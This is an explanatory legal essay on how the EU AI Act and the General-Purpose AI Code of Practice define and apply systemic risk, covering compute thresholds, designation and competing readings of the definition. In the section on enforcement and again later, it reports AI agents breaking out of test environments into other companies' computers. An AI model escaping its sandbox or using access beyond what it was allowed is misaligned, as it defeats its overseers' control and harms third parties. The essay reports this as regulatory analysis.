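# Systemic risk in the EU AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: how it is defined, listed and applied

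## The AI Act, the Code of Practice and the terms they use

The AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. Most of it works like product-safety law: a firm that wants to sell an AI product in the EU must meet requirements that depend on what the product is for. The Act bans a few uses and classes others, such as sorting job applicants, as high-risk, allowing them under conditions. It does not regulate most ordinary software.

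Large language models fit that scheme badly, because nobody can list in advance what people will do with them. The Act therefore covers "general-purpose AI models" separately in Chapter V, which sets stricter duties for the most capable ones, the models with "systemic risk". The Act describes those duties only briefly, and most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

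### Models and systems

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reprints this and the Act's other definitions as they stand after the July 2026 amendments.

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Recital 97 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law) treats a model as a component, which becomes a system once someone adds further parts such as a user interface. For example, OpenAI's o3 is a model. ChatGPT, the application through which people could use o3, is a system, and so is a bank's customer-service assistant that passes customers' questions to the same model.

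The distinction between models and systems determines who has which duties. The bank is responsible for its assistant under the rules on systems, and OpenAI is responsible for the model under Chapter V. The duties on systemic risk apply only to the model, which is a little awkward because much of what makes a model dangerous or safe in practice lies outside it, such as the tools it can operate, the filters around it and the computing power it runs on. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online in a copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, addresses this in a separate recital. The chapter covers only providers of models, but under the recital their risk assessments should take into account, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the software that will surround the model and the computing resources it will have in use.

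### From Article 55 to the Code

Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties under Article 53, mainly to document the model and have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds four more for providers of models with systemic risk, a status the Act presumes when training used more than a certain amount of computation. According to a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025), these providers must evaluate the model to identify and mitigate systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on.

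The duty to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks is rather vague, as CSET remarks. An engineer can't tell from it which risks to test for, how thoroughly to test, or what result should stop a release. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply these details. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, encourages and facilitates their drafting.

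The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and the Safety and Security chapter, the only one concerned with systemic risk, corresponds to Article 55. The Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, each broken down into measures, and appendices containing the lists of risks and the standards for testing. A signatory first writes a Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risk, and must confirm it at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. For each model, it then identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable using criteria already set out in the Framework. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must complete the full process at least once before release and send the AI Office a Model Report on the outcome. The remaining commitments cover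 cybersecurity, incident reports, internal responsibilities and record-keeping.

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office, among them the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, wrote the Code. The Commission announced the final version on 10 July 2025 in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), about ten weeks after the deadline in Article 56. By the Commission's count, the process began in July 2024 and involved more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states. The experts worked through three rounds of consultation, over 1,600 written submissions and the feedback from 40 workshops.

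In a statement published alongside the Safety and Security chapter, the responsible chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would ever fall under it. They wanted a review roughly every two years, and the AI Office has since undertaken to review the Code at least that often. On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion endorsing the Code. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records the Commission's reservation that the Code has no formal performance indicators, though the Commission thought the reporting commitments adequate for now.

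### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other adequate means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta has not signed any chapter, and had already announced its refusal when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also not on the list.

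The number of signatories is a poor measure of the safety chapter's reach. Many are small firms, and if the chairs' estimate is roughly right, most signatories have no model to which the chapter applies. It matters more whether the few companies at the frontier have signed, and most of the American ones have. Companies that have not signed must still follow the law. If Meta places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, Article 55 binds it exactly as it binds Google.

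### What signing is worth in law

The Code is voluntary and, in the European Commission's words, "does not impose obligations". The obligations come from the Act, and the Code describes one way for a provider to show that it has met them. However, according to the objectives at the start of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

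Some commentators have overstated the Code's legal effect. CSET's otherwise careful summary said that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that anyone who adheres to the Code complies with the Act. In EU product law, that term applies to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, regulators must presume that a firm following it complies with the duties it covers, until someone shows otherwise. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only the standard brings the presumption. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, had this right from the start.

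The EU legislature has since put the point beyond argument. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 law that amends the AI Act, describes codes of practice as having limited legal effect and adds that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The same law removed a power that might have given the Code more weight. In the original Article 56(6), which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act (a binding decision on how to apply a law) and give it "general validity" across the EU. Now the Commission only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the assessment. (The recital refers providers to Article 54(2) for their right to rely on codes. Article 54 is about authorised representatives, so this looks like a slip for 55(2).)

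The difference would matter if a signatory carried out every measure in the chapter and its model still caused a disaster that better testing would have caught. The Commission would have to rebut a presumption of conformity before finding a breach of Article 55, but without one it can weigh the signatory's adherence as evidence and still find a breach.

Signing the Code still has practical value. The Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, so they don't have to justify their own method from scratch. Article 101 of the amended Act also requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

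### What counts as a risk

Article 3(2) defines risk for the whole Act as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It gives no formula for combining them. The obvious method is to multiply them, which makes a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people equal to the certainty of ten deaths. Many people would fear the rare disaster more, and nothing in Article 3(2) prevents a provider from weighting it more heavily. The Act does not define harm, though recital 5 mentions physical, psychological, societal and economic kinds.

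The Code applies the definition by having signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they can give these estimates in numbers or in words, using anything from a simple risk matrix to a full probability distribution. Two companies can therefore both follow the Code and produce estimates that can't be compared.

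The AI Act defines "systemic risk" separately from "risk", in Article 3(65), and ties it to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Where the Code's list of risks is unclear, signatories are to read it in good faith in the light of both definitions. This is difficult because the definition of "risk" starts from harm, while that of "systemic risk" starts from what a model can do.

Risks can be sorted in at least three ways: by harm, by hazard or by capability. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die. Sorting by harm, or what people lost, puts the case under deaths, with epidemics and bad medical advice. Sorting by hazard, or the event that did the damage, puts it under cyberattacks, including those that cost money and kill nobody. Sorting by capability, or what the model was able to do, puts it under finding and exploiting software flaws,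 a skill the hospital's own security staff may also use for defence. The law's purpose is to prevent harm, but harms often appear late and have many causes. Developers can test for a capability before release, but a capability does no harm on its own. The Code uses a mix of these approaches. Public health, one of its broad types of risk, is something that can be harmed; cyber offence is closer to a hazard; and the thresholds for release rest mainly on capability.

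### Dates, powers and fines

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 113, in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, delayed the power to fine model providers by another year. During that year, if signatories to the Code had not yet implemented every commitment, the AI Office would presume good faith and help them catch up. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to the three models that the chairs gave as examples when the Code came out: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

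Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had its full powers. It can demand documents and information from a provider and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, withholding information or refusing access to the model.

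The amending law of July 2026 came into force on 27 July, a few days before these powers did. It is best known for postponing the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It postponed nothing for providers of models with systemic risk, and it left Article 3(2), Articles 51 to 55 and the maximum fines unchanged. It extended the AI Office's sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so one authority now supervises, with some exceptions, both o3 and ChatGPT. It also added a sentence entitling the AI Office to "adequate resources", without specifying a figure. In 2025 the chairs had supported a figure of 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit alone.

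The first test of the new powers is under way. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves) from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other companies' computers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked both companies in November for further detail on the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment and security. Stanciuc (2026) wrote on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

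Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that there is a dispute over whether the Act covers such incidents. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers the tests. Article 2(8) does exempt research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Article 55 also expressly includes systemic risks that stem from a model's development. Which provision prevails may depend on whether the model was already on the market when its agents got out.

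## Deciding which models are covered

Article 55 binds a provider only if its model is general-purpose and has systemic risk. The first condition is hard to measure because the Act requires "significant generality" without explaining what that is. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a rough test: the Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. Training a model with a billion parameters, the numbers it adjusts as it learns, on a large amount of data takes about that much computation. A model that can only transcribe speech or only play chess does not qualify, even at 10^24 operations. The guidelines do not bind providers, since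 only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

This test excludes some models that seem relevant to systemic risk. A likely example is ESM3, which generates proteins. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it meets many of the criteria the Act associates with systemic risk. To argue that ESM3 could count as general-purpose, the paper cites recital 98, which treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision (predicting missing parts of the data). It also concedes that the Act is ambiguous about biological models. The Commission's examples of models out of scope include one for weather patterns, so a protein model would probably be out of scope too. In that case, the Act would exclude ESM3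 before anyone assessed how dangerous it is, despite its obvious bearing on biological risk.

### High-impact capabilities

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, European Commission website, wording as of July 2026). The first, in Article 51(1)(a), applies if the model has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Evaluators are to establish this with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

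The definition compares models with one another and doesn't specify any dangerous ability, so the best model would qualify even if every model were harmless. It also doesn't specify how close to the best a model has to be, or how to treat one that leads on coding but trails on everything else. The Commission can settle such questions through delegated acts, which are binding rules that amend or fill in the less essential parts of a law. It had not yet specified the tools and benchmarks when it issued its guidelines in July 2025. In practice, a presumption about computation in Article 51(2) therefore determines most classifications.

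### Designation by the Commission

A model is also covered under Article 51(1)(b) if the Commission decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to high-impact capabilities. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must take into account. Several are technical: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of computation, the kinds of input and output, and the model's results on benchmarks, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. For models that power AI agents, the AI Act Service Desk advises that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The remaining criteria concern the model's reach. They are its number of registered end-users and its impact on the market, which is presumed to be high once at least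 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a legal critique of the Act's concept of systemic risk, gives a figure of one million for end-users, but the Annex contains no such figure. Reaching a million users therefore doesn't put a chatbot over any threshold in the Act, and the Commission has to judge how much that number matters. Carey is right that the Annex assigns no weights to its criteria and leaves it unclear whether a model must meet all of them or only some.

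Reach is the criterion that could change the scope of the law most, because it does not depend on a model's capabilities. Under recital 111 (reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*), a model should count as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due ...". That would let the Commission designate a cheap, mediocre model built into the software of 10,000 European firms. But *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) points out that the Annex XIII criteria still depend on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Recitals cannot override an article, though the words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) favour the wider reading. A designation based on reach alone would probably be challenged in court.

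### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The Commission concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy for capability. Its advantage is that providers can estimate it fairly easily, as a single number that usually rises in proportion to both the size of the model and the amount of training data. For language models, a common rule is:

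operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and about four are used to calculate how to correct the parameters.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. These are roughly the figures for two of Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024. With the same number of parameters, the smaller model would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

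The rule covers only the main training run. Recital 111 counts all activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Suppose the provider of the 70-billion-parameter model had used its 405-billion-parameter model to write 5 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token instead of six, so this adds 2 × (405 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12), or about 4.1 × 10^24 operations, and brings the total to 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Two models of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, can therefore fall on different sides of the threshold.

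The threshold is a total number of operations, although Carey describes it as a rate, in operations per second. SpringLex's *Annex XIII*, taken from the EU's Official Journal, confirms that the measure in that annex is also a total. People often confuse the two because the abbreviation FLOP looks like FLOPS, the unit for the speed of a chip. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^25 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. A thousand such chips would take four months, but the Act would treat the resulting model the same way.

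### Notification and rebuttal

Under Article 52 (set out in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that its model will meet it. Developers reserve their chips well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the two weeks start then, possibly months before the model is finished. The provider reports the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it was calculated. According to recital 112, early notice is especially important for models that the provider plans to release as open source, because safeguards may be harder to apply after release.

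A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting compute, because the Commission regards everything the provider does to a model after the main training run as development of the same model. A model can therefore cross the threshold after it has gone on the market.

The guidelines leave a gap for highly efficient models. A model that matches the frontier has systemic risk under Article 51(1)(a), however little computation it took, and Article 52(1), read on its own, would require its provider to notify the Commission. But until a delegated act adds other criteria, the Commission treats notification as required only when a model's training computation crosses 10^25 operations or when an existing high-impact model is modified using more than a certain amount of computation. A company that reached the frontier with 9 × 10^24 operations would therefore have all the duties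 of Article 55 but would not have to notify the Commission. The AI Office would have to find the model itself or wait for an alert from the scientific panel.

When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones despite the computation used to train it. The burden of proof is on the provider, which should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission then assesses whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. Before rejecting them, it must hear the provider and give it access to the file. The provider's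 duties continue during this process. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but they can return if the facts change substantially or turn out to have been wrong.

Safeguards do not exempt a model from being classified as having systemic risk. If a provider builds a filter that blocks every question about dangerous pathogens, the Commission will count it only as one of the mitigations that Article 55 requires. Hacker and colleagues read the Act differently, arguing that high-impact capabilities alone cannot be enough for classification because a model with near-perfect guardrails might not exhibit any systemic risk. The Commission's position is stronger, because guardrails fail and users find ways around them. If a provider could avoid classification by pointing to its safeguards, it would also avoid the duty to check that they work. Still, the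 Commission accepts in principle that a model could have high-impact capabilities and no systemic risk, and after excluding safeguards it gives no example of such a model.

If the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reassess the designation, but only for objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must also publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

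### More capability from less computation

Developers find better training methods and data every year, so they need fewer operations to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated the rate of this improvement, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports as about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today will take 1.7 × 10^24 in a year and 2.8 × 10^23 in two. After a little over two and a half years, it will take less than 10^23, the Commission's threshold for treating a model as general-purpose.

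Nobody knows the rate precisely. Ho and colleagues checked their estimate by looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less computation and fitting a line wherever they had at least three models. They also estimated how much capability rose each year for a fixed amount of computation. These estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on their scale, with a median of about 0.4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for tenfold or more and warns that all such estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. The rate mainly affects how soon developers could match a model above the threshold with one below it. For the 405-billion-parameter model, which used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, this would take about nine months at sixfold a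 year and about two years at twofold.

Developers have already released stronger models that probably took less computation to train than their predecessors. The International AI Safety Report gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks despite likely using less training computation. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes training after the main run, according to a clarification relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the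 forum LessWrong. That makes it roughly comparable to the Act's cumulative count.

Kaplan's figures show that the margin is thin, but not that any frontier model has fallen outside the presumption, since a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP can still be well above the 10^25 threshold. If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, it falls tenfold in about fifteen months. After that, a developer could match a 10^26 model from late 2026 without reaching the threshold.

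Under Article 51(3) the Commission can change the threshold and add other indicators. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text after the main training run. Kaplan's article on pretraining loss discusses how AI companies might pace their own progress and does not address EU law. Loss would track capability more directly than computation does, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. It would therefore be of limited use for judging, for example, a model's ability to find software flaws.

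### The moving target

Even with a better measure, it would still be unclear what to compare a model with. "Most advanced" is relative, so a model could leave the category because a competitor released a stronger one, without becoming any safer. In the September 2025 draft of their paper, Hacker and colleagues distinguish two readings of the phrase. On the dynamic reading, it refers to a constantly changing set of models, perhaps the top five in a public ranking. They prefer the static reading, in which it refers to a more or less fixed level, such as the frontier of August 2024, when the Act entered into force.

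They object that under the dynamic reading, GPT-4o could lose its systemic-risk status within months even though its users, its place in critical systems and its potential for harm had not changed. Developers also move their attention to new models, so old ones may get fewer security fixes just as they lose that status. Companies could not plan, because their duties would depend on their competitors' release dates. The threshold would also become almost pointless, since a provider could cross 10^25 and immediately rebut the presumption by showing that other models were better.

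The Commission nevertheless chose the dynamic reading. In its guidelines, it expects the level of high-impact capabilities to rise over time and says the term does not refer to a fixed level. This reading fits the text better, because Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds so that they "reflect the state of the art". That requirement would make little sense if models were always measured against the frontier of August 2024.

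The dynamic reading is also less unstable than Hacker and colleagues fear, at least for models already in the category. Providers submit their rebuttal with the notification, and the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time. Article 52 provides for later reassessment only of models the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. It has no procedure for removing a model that entered through its own capabilities merely because the model has aged. A provider might argue that an old model no longer "has" high-impact capabilities and so drops out automatically, but relying on that argument without the Commission's agreement would be risky. The threshold still matters because it makes the provider notify the Commission and puts the burden of proof on the provider, and because the Commission takes into account how far above 10^25 the model is.

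The dynamic reading is weakest when applied to new models. Suppose a company releases a frontier model in 2026 and a competitor releases one with identical capabilities in 2028. The first model is covered and may well stay covered, but the second can fall outside the category if the frontier has advanced, even though it is just as capable and may have more users. If those capabilities were dangerous enough to justify testing in 2026, there should be a reason why they no longer are, such as better defences or two years of experience without serious harm, but the dynamic reading does not require anyone to give one.

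The static reading treats the two models alike, but it would also make the category keep growing, a problem Hacker and colleagues do not work through. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^25 operations in August 2024 took less than 3 × 10^23 by August 2026. Carey counted 63 models at 10^24 at the end of 2024 and about 25 above 10^25 in 2025. Under a fixed standard, many models far smaller than those at the frontier would now qualify, and the safety chapter would soon apply to more than the 5 to 15 providers the chairs expected. Hacker and colleagues allow for slight increases in the level, but these would not keep up with gains of this size.

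The two readings imply opposite changes to the threshold. The International AI Safety Report estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If the category is meant to follow the frontier, the threshold should rise, because 10^25 will catch more and more models that are nowhere near it. The threshold should fall if the category is meant to follow a fixed capability, since more efficient training allows models to reach that capability with less computation. Article 51(3) mentions both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change but does not give a direction. As of July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25.

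Hacker and colleagues' more useful proposal is to separate the question of what makes a risk systemic from the question of which providers should have to carry out the work in Article 55, which the Act treats as one. Legislators could then limit the duties to models above some amount of computation, or to companies above some size. They could openly defend the limit as a way to spare small firms and concentrate enforcement, without pretending that weaker models cannot cause systemic harm. This change would require another amendment to the Act.

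### Risk in the model, harm in the system

The Act applies its systemic-risk classification only to models, which Carey considers too narrow. Carey argues that a model creates the potential for systemic risk, which becomes real in the system built on it, yet someone who builds a product on the model has mainly transparency duties unless the product falls into one of the Act's high-risk classes. A systemic risk could therefore materialise in a product that the Act treats as minimal-risk, and Carey worries that companies will exploit this by putting powerful models into products that nominally need little oversight.

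There is still good reason to start with the model because, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains, its capabilities can have widespread effects before anyone deploys it for a specific purpose. The agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other companies' computers in 2026 were being tested, and no customer's product was involved. The Code also addresses part of Carey's objection. Recital (b) of its safety chapter covers the software and computing resources around a model, and Appendix 1.3.3 includes access to tools and the number of users among the possible sources of systemic risk.

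This brings the system into the assessment only as far as the model's provider can foresee it. Suppose a bank connects a customer-service assistant built on an OpenAI model to its payment system and lets it move money without human approval. OpenAI can foresee that customers will give its models tools, but it may not know about this arrangement. The bank, which does know, has no duty under Article 55 to assess systemic risk. Carey admits that the obvious remedy, giving more duties to companies that build on models, could overburden small firms and scatter responsibility for managing the risk.

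Carey goes too far, however, in claiming that any system built on a model with systemic risk necessarily carries that risk. If the bank's assistant only lets customers choose from twenty fixed questions about their accounts, nobody can use it to get the model's information on pathogens or software flaws. The product's risk depends on what the bank lets the model do and who can use it. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own model. This helps with ChatGPT, where OpenAI makes those choices, but it does not cover the bank's assistant.

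## Testing whether a risk counts as systemic

A provider with a model above the threshold still has to work out which of the model's risks are systemic, because only those matter for Article 55. The same model might give bad tax advice, leak a customer's address and help someone make a nerve agent. The Code lists four risks as systemic, and every signatory must assess them. For any other risk, the provider has to apply the definition in Article 3(65) itself. The July 2026 amending law did not clarify that definition. Its only changes to Article 3 were a new meaning for "safety component" and two added definitions of smaller firms.

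The European Commission quotes the definition in full in its guidelines. Written out as a test, it has four parts. A risk is systemic if:

1. it is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models;
2. it has a significant impact on the Union market;
3. the reason for that impact is either the models' reach or their negative effects, actual or reasonably foreseeable, on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole; and
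4. it can spread at scale across the value chain, the sequence of firms and users through which a model passes into products and services.

A risk that fails any part of the test is not systemic, however serious it is. The Act defines general-purpose models, risk and high-impact capabilities, but not phrases such as "specific to", "Union market" and "across the value chain", each of which has more than one plausible meaning.

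### "Specific to" high-impact capabilities

Under the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to" the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter called this requirement the core component of the definition, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. It is also the part that lawyers dispute most. "Specific to" could mean that only frontier models pose the risk, that they make it worse, or merely that they have the capability behind it. Hacker and colleagues examine all three readings.

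On the strictest reading, a risk is systemic only if frontier models alone pose it. Hardly any risk would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks, disinformation and, to some extent, biological weapons. It would be strange for the EU to create a special class of risk and leave it almost empty.

The middle reading compares levels of risk. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. On this reading, a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities if that combination is significantly higher with a frontier model than with a less advanced one. Suppose an older model raises the yearly chance of an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals from 1% to 1.2%, and a frontier model raises it to 3%. The attack is two and a half times as likely with the frontier model as with the older one, so the risk meets the test. Now suppose that models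 of every generation raise the yearly chance of a huge wave of identity fraud from 20% to 30%. This increase is much larger, but the risk does not meet the test because the frontier model raises it no further than the older one does. Hacker and colleagues accept that, as a matter of law, a risk can be high in absolute terms and still not be systemic.

The loosest reading requires only that frontier models have the relevant capability, even if weaker models have it too. Writing fluent text would then count as a high-impact capability, and false or discriminatory text could easily be a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a definition this open but conclude that the Act rules it out. Article 51 identifies high-impact capabilities by benchmark results and training computation, which would make little sense if those capabilities included something nearly every language model can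 do.

That leaves the comparison of levels, which is the best available reading. But the Act doesn't say which less advanced model to use for the comparison, a difficulty that Hacker and colleagues do not pursue. If it is the previous year's best model, a slowly growing risk may never qualify. A risk that rises by 15% each year doubles in five years, but a provider could argue every year that the latest increase was not significant. If the comparison were with a fixed model from, say, 2023, that risk would qualify, but after enough years almost every other risk would too. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a standard that changes over time, so the comparison model presumably changes as well, but nobody has specified how far behind the most advanced models it should be.

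Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, while the Commission's guidelines paraphrase this as risk "specific to the most advanced" models. The two descriptions can give different answers when a risk grows because a model is popular. People use the best models for more purposes and may trust them more, so a slight flaw in one of them can do more damage than a bad flaw in a little-known model. Hacker and colleagues use this to argue that large-scale discrimination should be treated as systemic. Their argument fits the paraphrase well but Article 3(65) less well, because the extra damage comes from the number of users and not from anything the model can do.

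The chairs had asked the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. The guidelines came out eight days after the chairs' statement. They repeat that systemic risks are specific to high-impact capabilities, but do not explain how a provider should determine whether a risk meets that condition.

### The Union market

The requirement of an impact on the Union market probably comes from the EU's limited powers to legislate. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that remove obstacles to the internal market.

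Read narrowly, the phrase covers only economic effects. Suppose a foreign intelligence service uses a frontier model to swing a referendum in one member state, and no business loses money. On the narrow reading, this would not be a systemic risk, even though it harms the whole country.

Hacker and colleagues reject that outcome. They argue that the Union market is created by law and that fundamental rights are among the rules that make it up, so a serious effect on rights is an effect on the market. They also note that the Act aims to protect fundamental rights. They concede that the wording is not conclusive, because a provider or regulator must still show a separate market impact.

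That concession is serious because it would make the market requirement redundant. Article 3(65) refers to an impact on the market *due to* negative effects on rights, which makes harm to rights the cause and market impact the result. If rights are already part of the market, the cause and the result are the same thing. Hacker and colleagues want the legislature to delete the market requirement from Article 3(65). Until then, they want guidelines or a new recital to confirm that the impact need not be economic.

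A simpler argument reaches much the same conclusion. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. The DSA refers to systemic risks "in the Union" and doesn't mention a market, yet it is also based on Article 114. Palumbo infers that the difference in wording may not matter in practice, since large harms to society affect the market indirectly. For example, an epidemic closes shops, and a manipulated referendum can unsettle investors. This argument doesn't require a theory of what a market consists of, and it distinguishes the harm to society from its effect on the market.

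If Palumbo is right, the market requirement excludes very little. It could still exclude harms that are severe for the people affected but economically trivial, such as covert surveillance of a small religious minority. The word "significant" might exclude more, but the Act sets no threshold for it in euros, people or member states.

### Reach or harm

Carey reads the "or" in the third part of the test literally, so the risk arises either from a model's broad influence or from its potential for harm. Oddly, a model that half of Europe's companies use would then meet this part of the test even if its only impact were lower costs, because its reach plainly gives it a significant impact on the market.

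Reach can't replace harm altogether, because under Article 3(2) there is no risk without a possible harm. At most, reach can replace the requirement that the harm affect one of the five listed interests. Suppose 3,000 shops and banks process payments through the same model, and an error in the model stops those payments for two days. The losses are purely commercial, with no harm to anyone's health, safety or rights. If reach replaced the requirement, a risk like that could still count as systemic.

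The payment outage would then have to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and it probably isn't, because any software that thousands of firms share, including a mediocre model, can stop their payments. The more a risk depends on how many people use a model, the less it depends on how capable the model is, so the reach and capability conditions are hard to meet together. The risks that could meet both are mostly ones that frontier capabilities create and wide use makes worse, such as a new trick for getting past the safeguards of a model with hundreds of millions of users. But that risk would also qualify through its effects on safety or public security, regardless of reach. The definition therefore makes reach a separate way to qualify, but this adds very little to the list of systemic risks.

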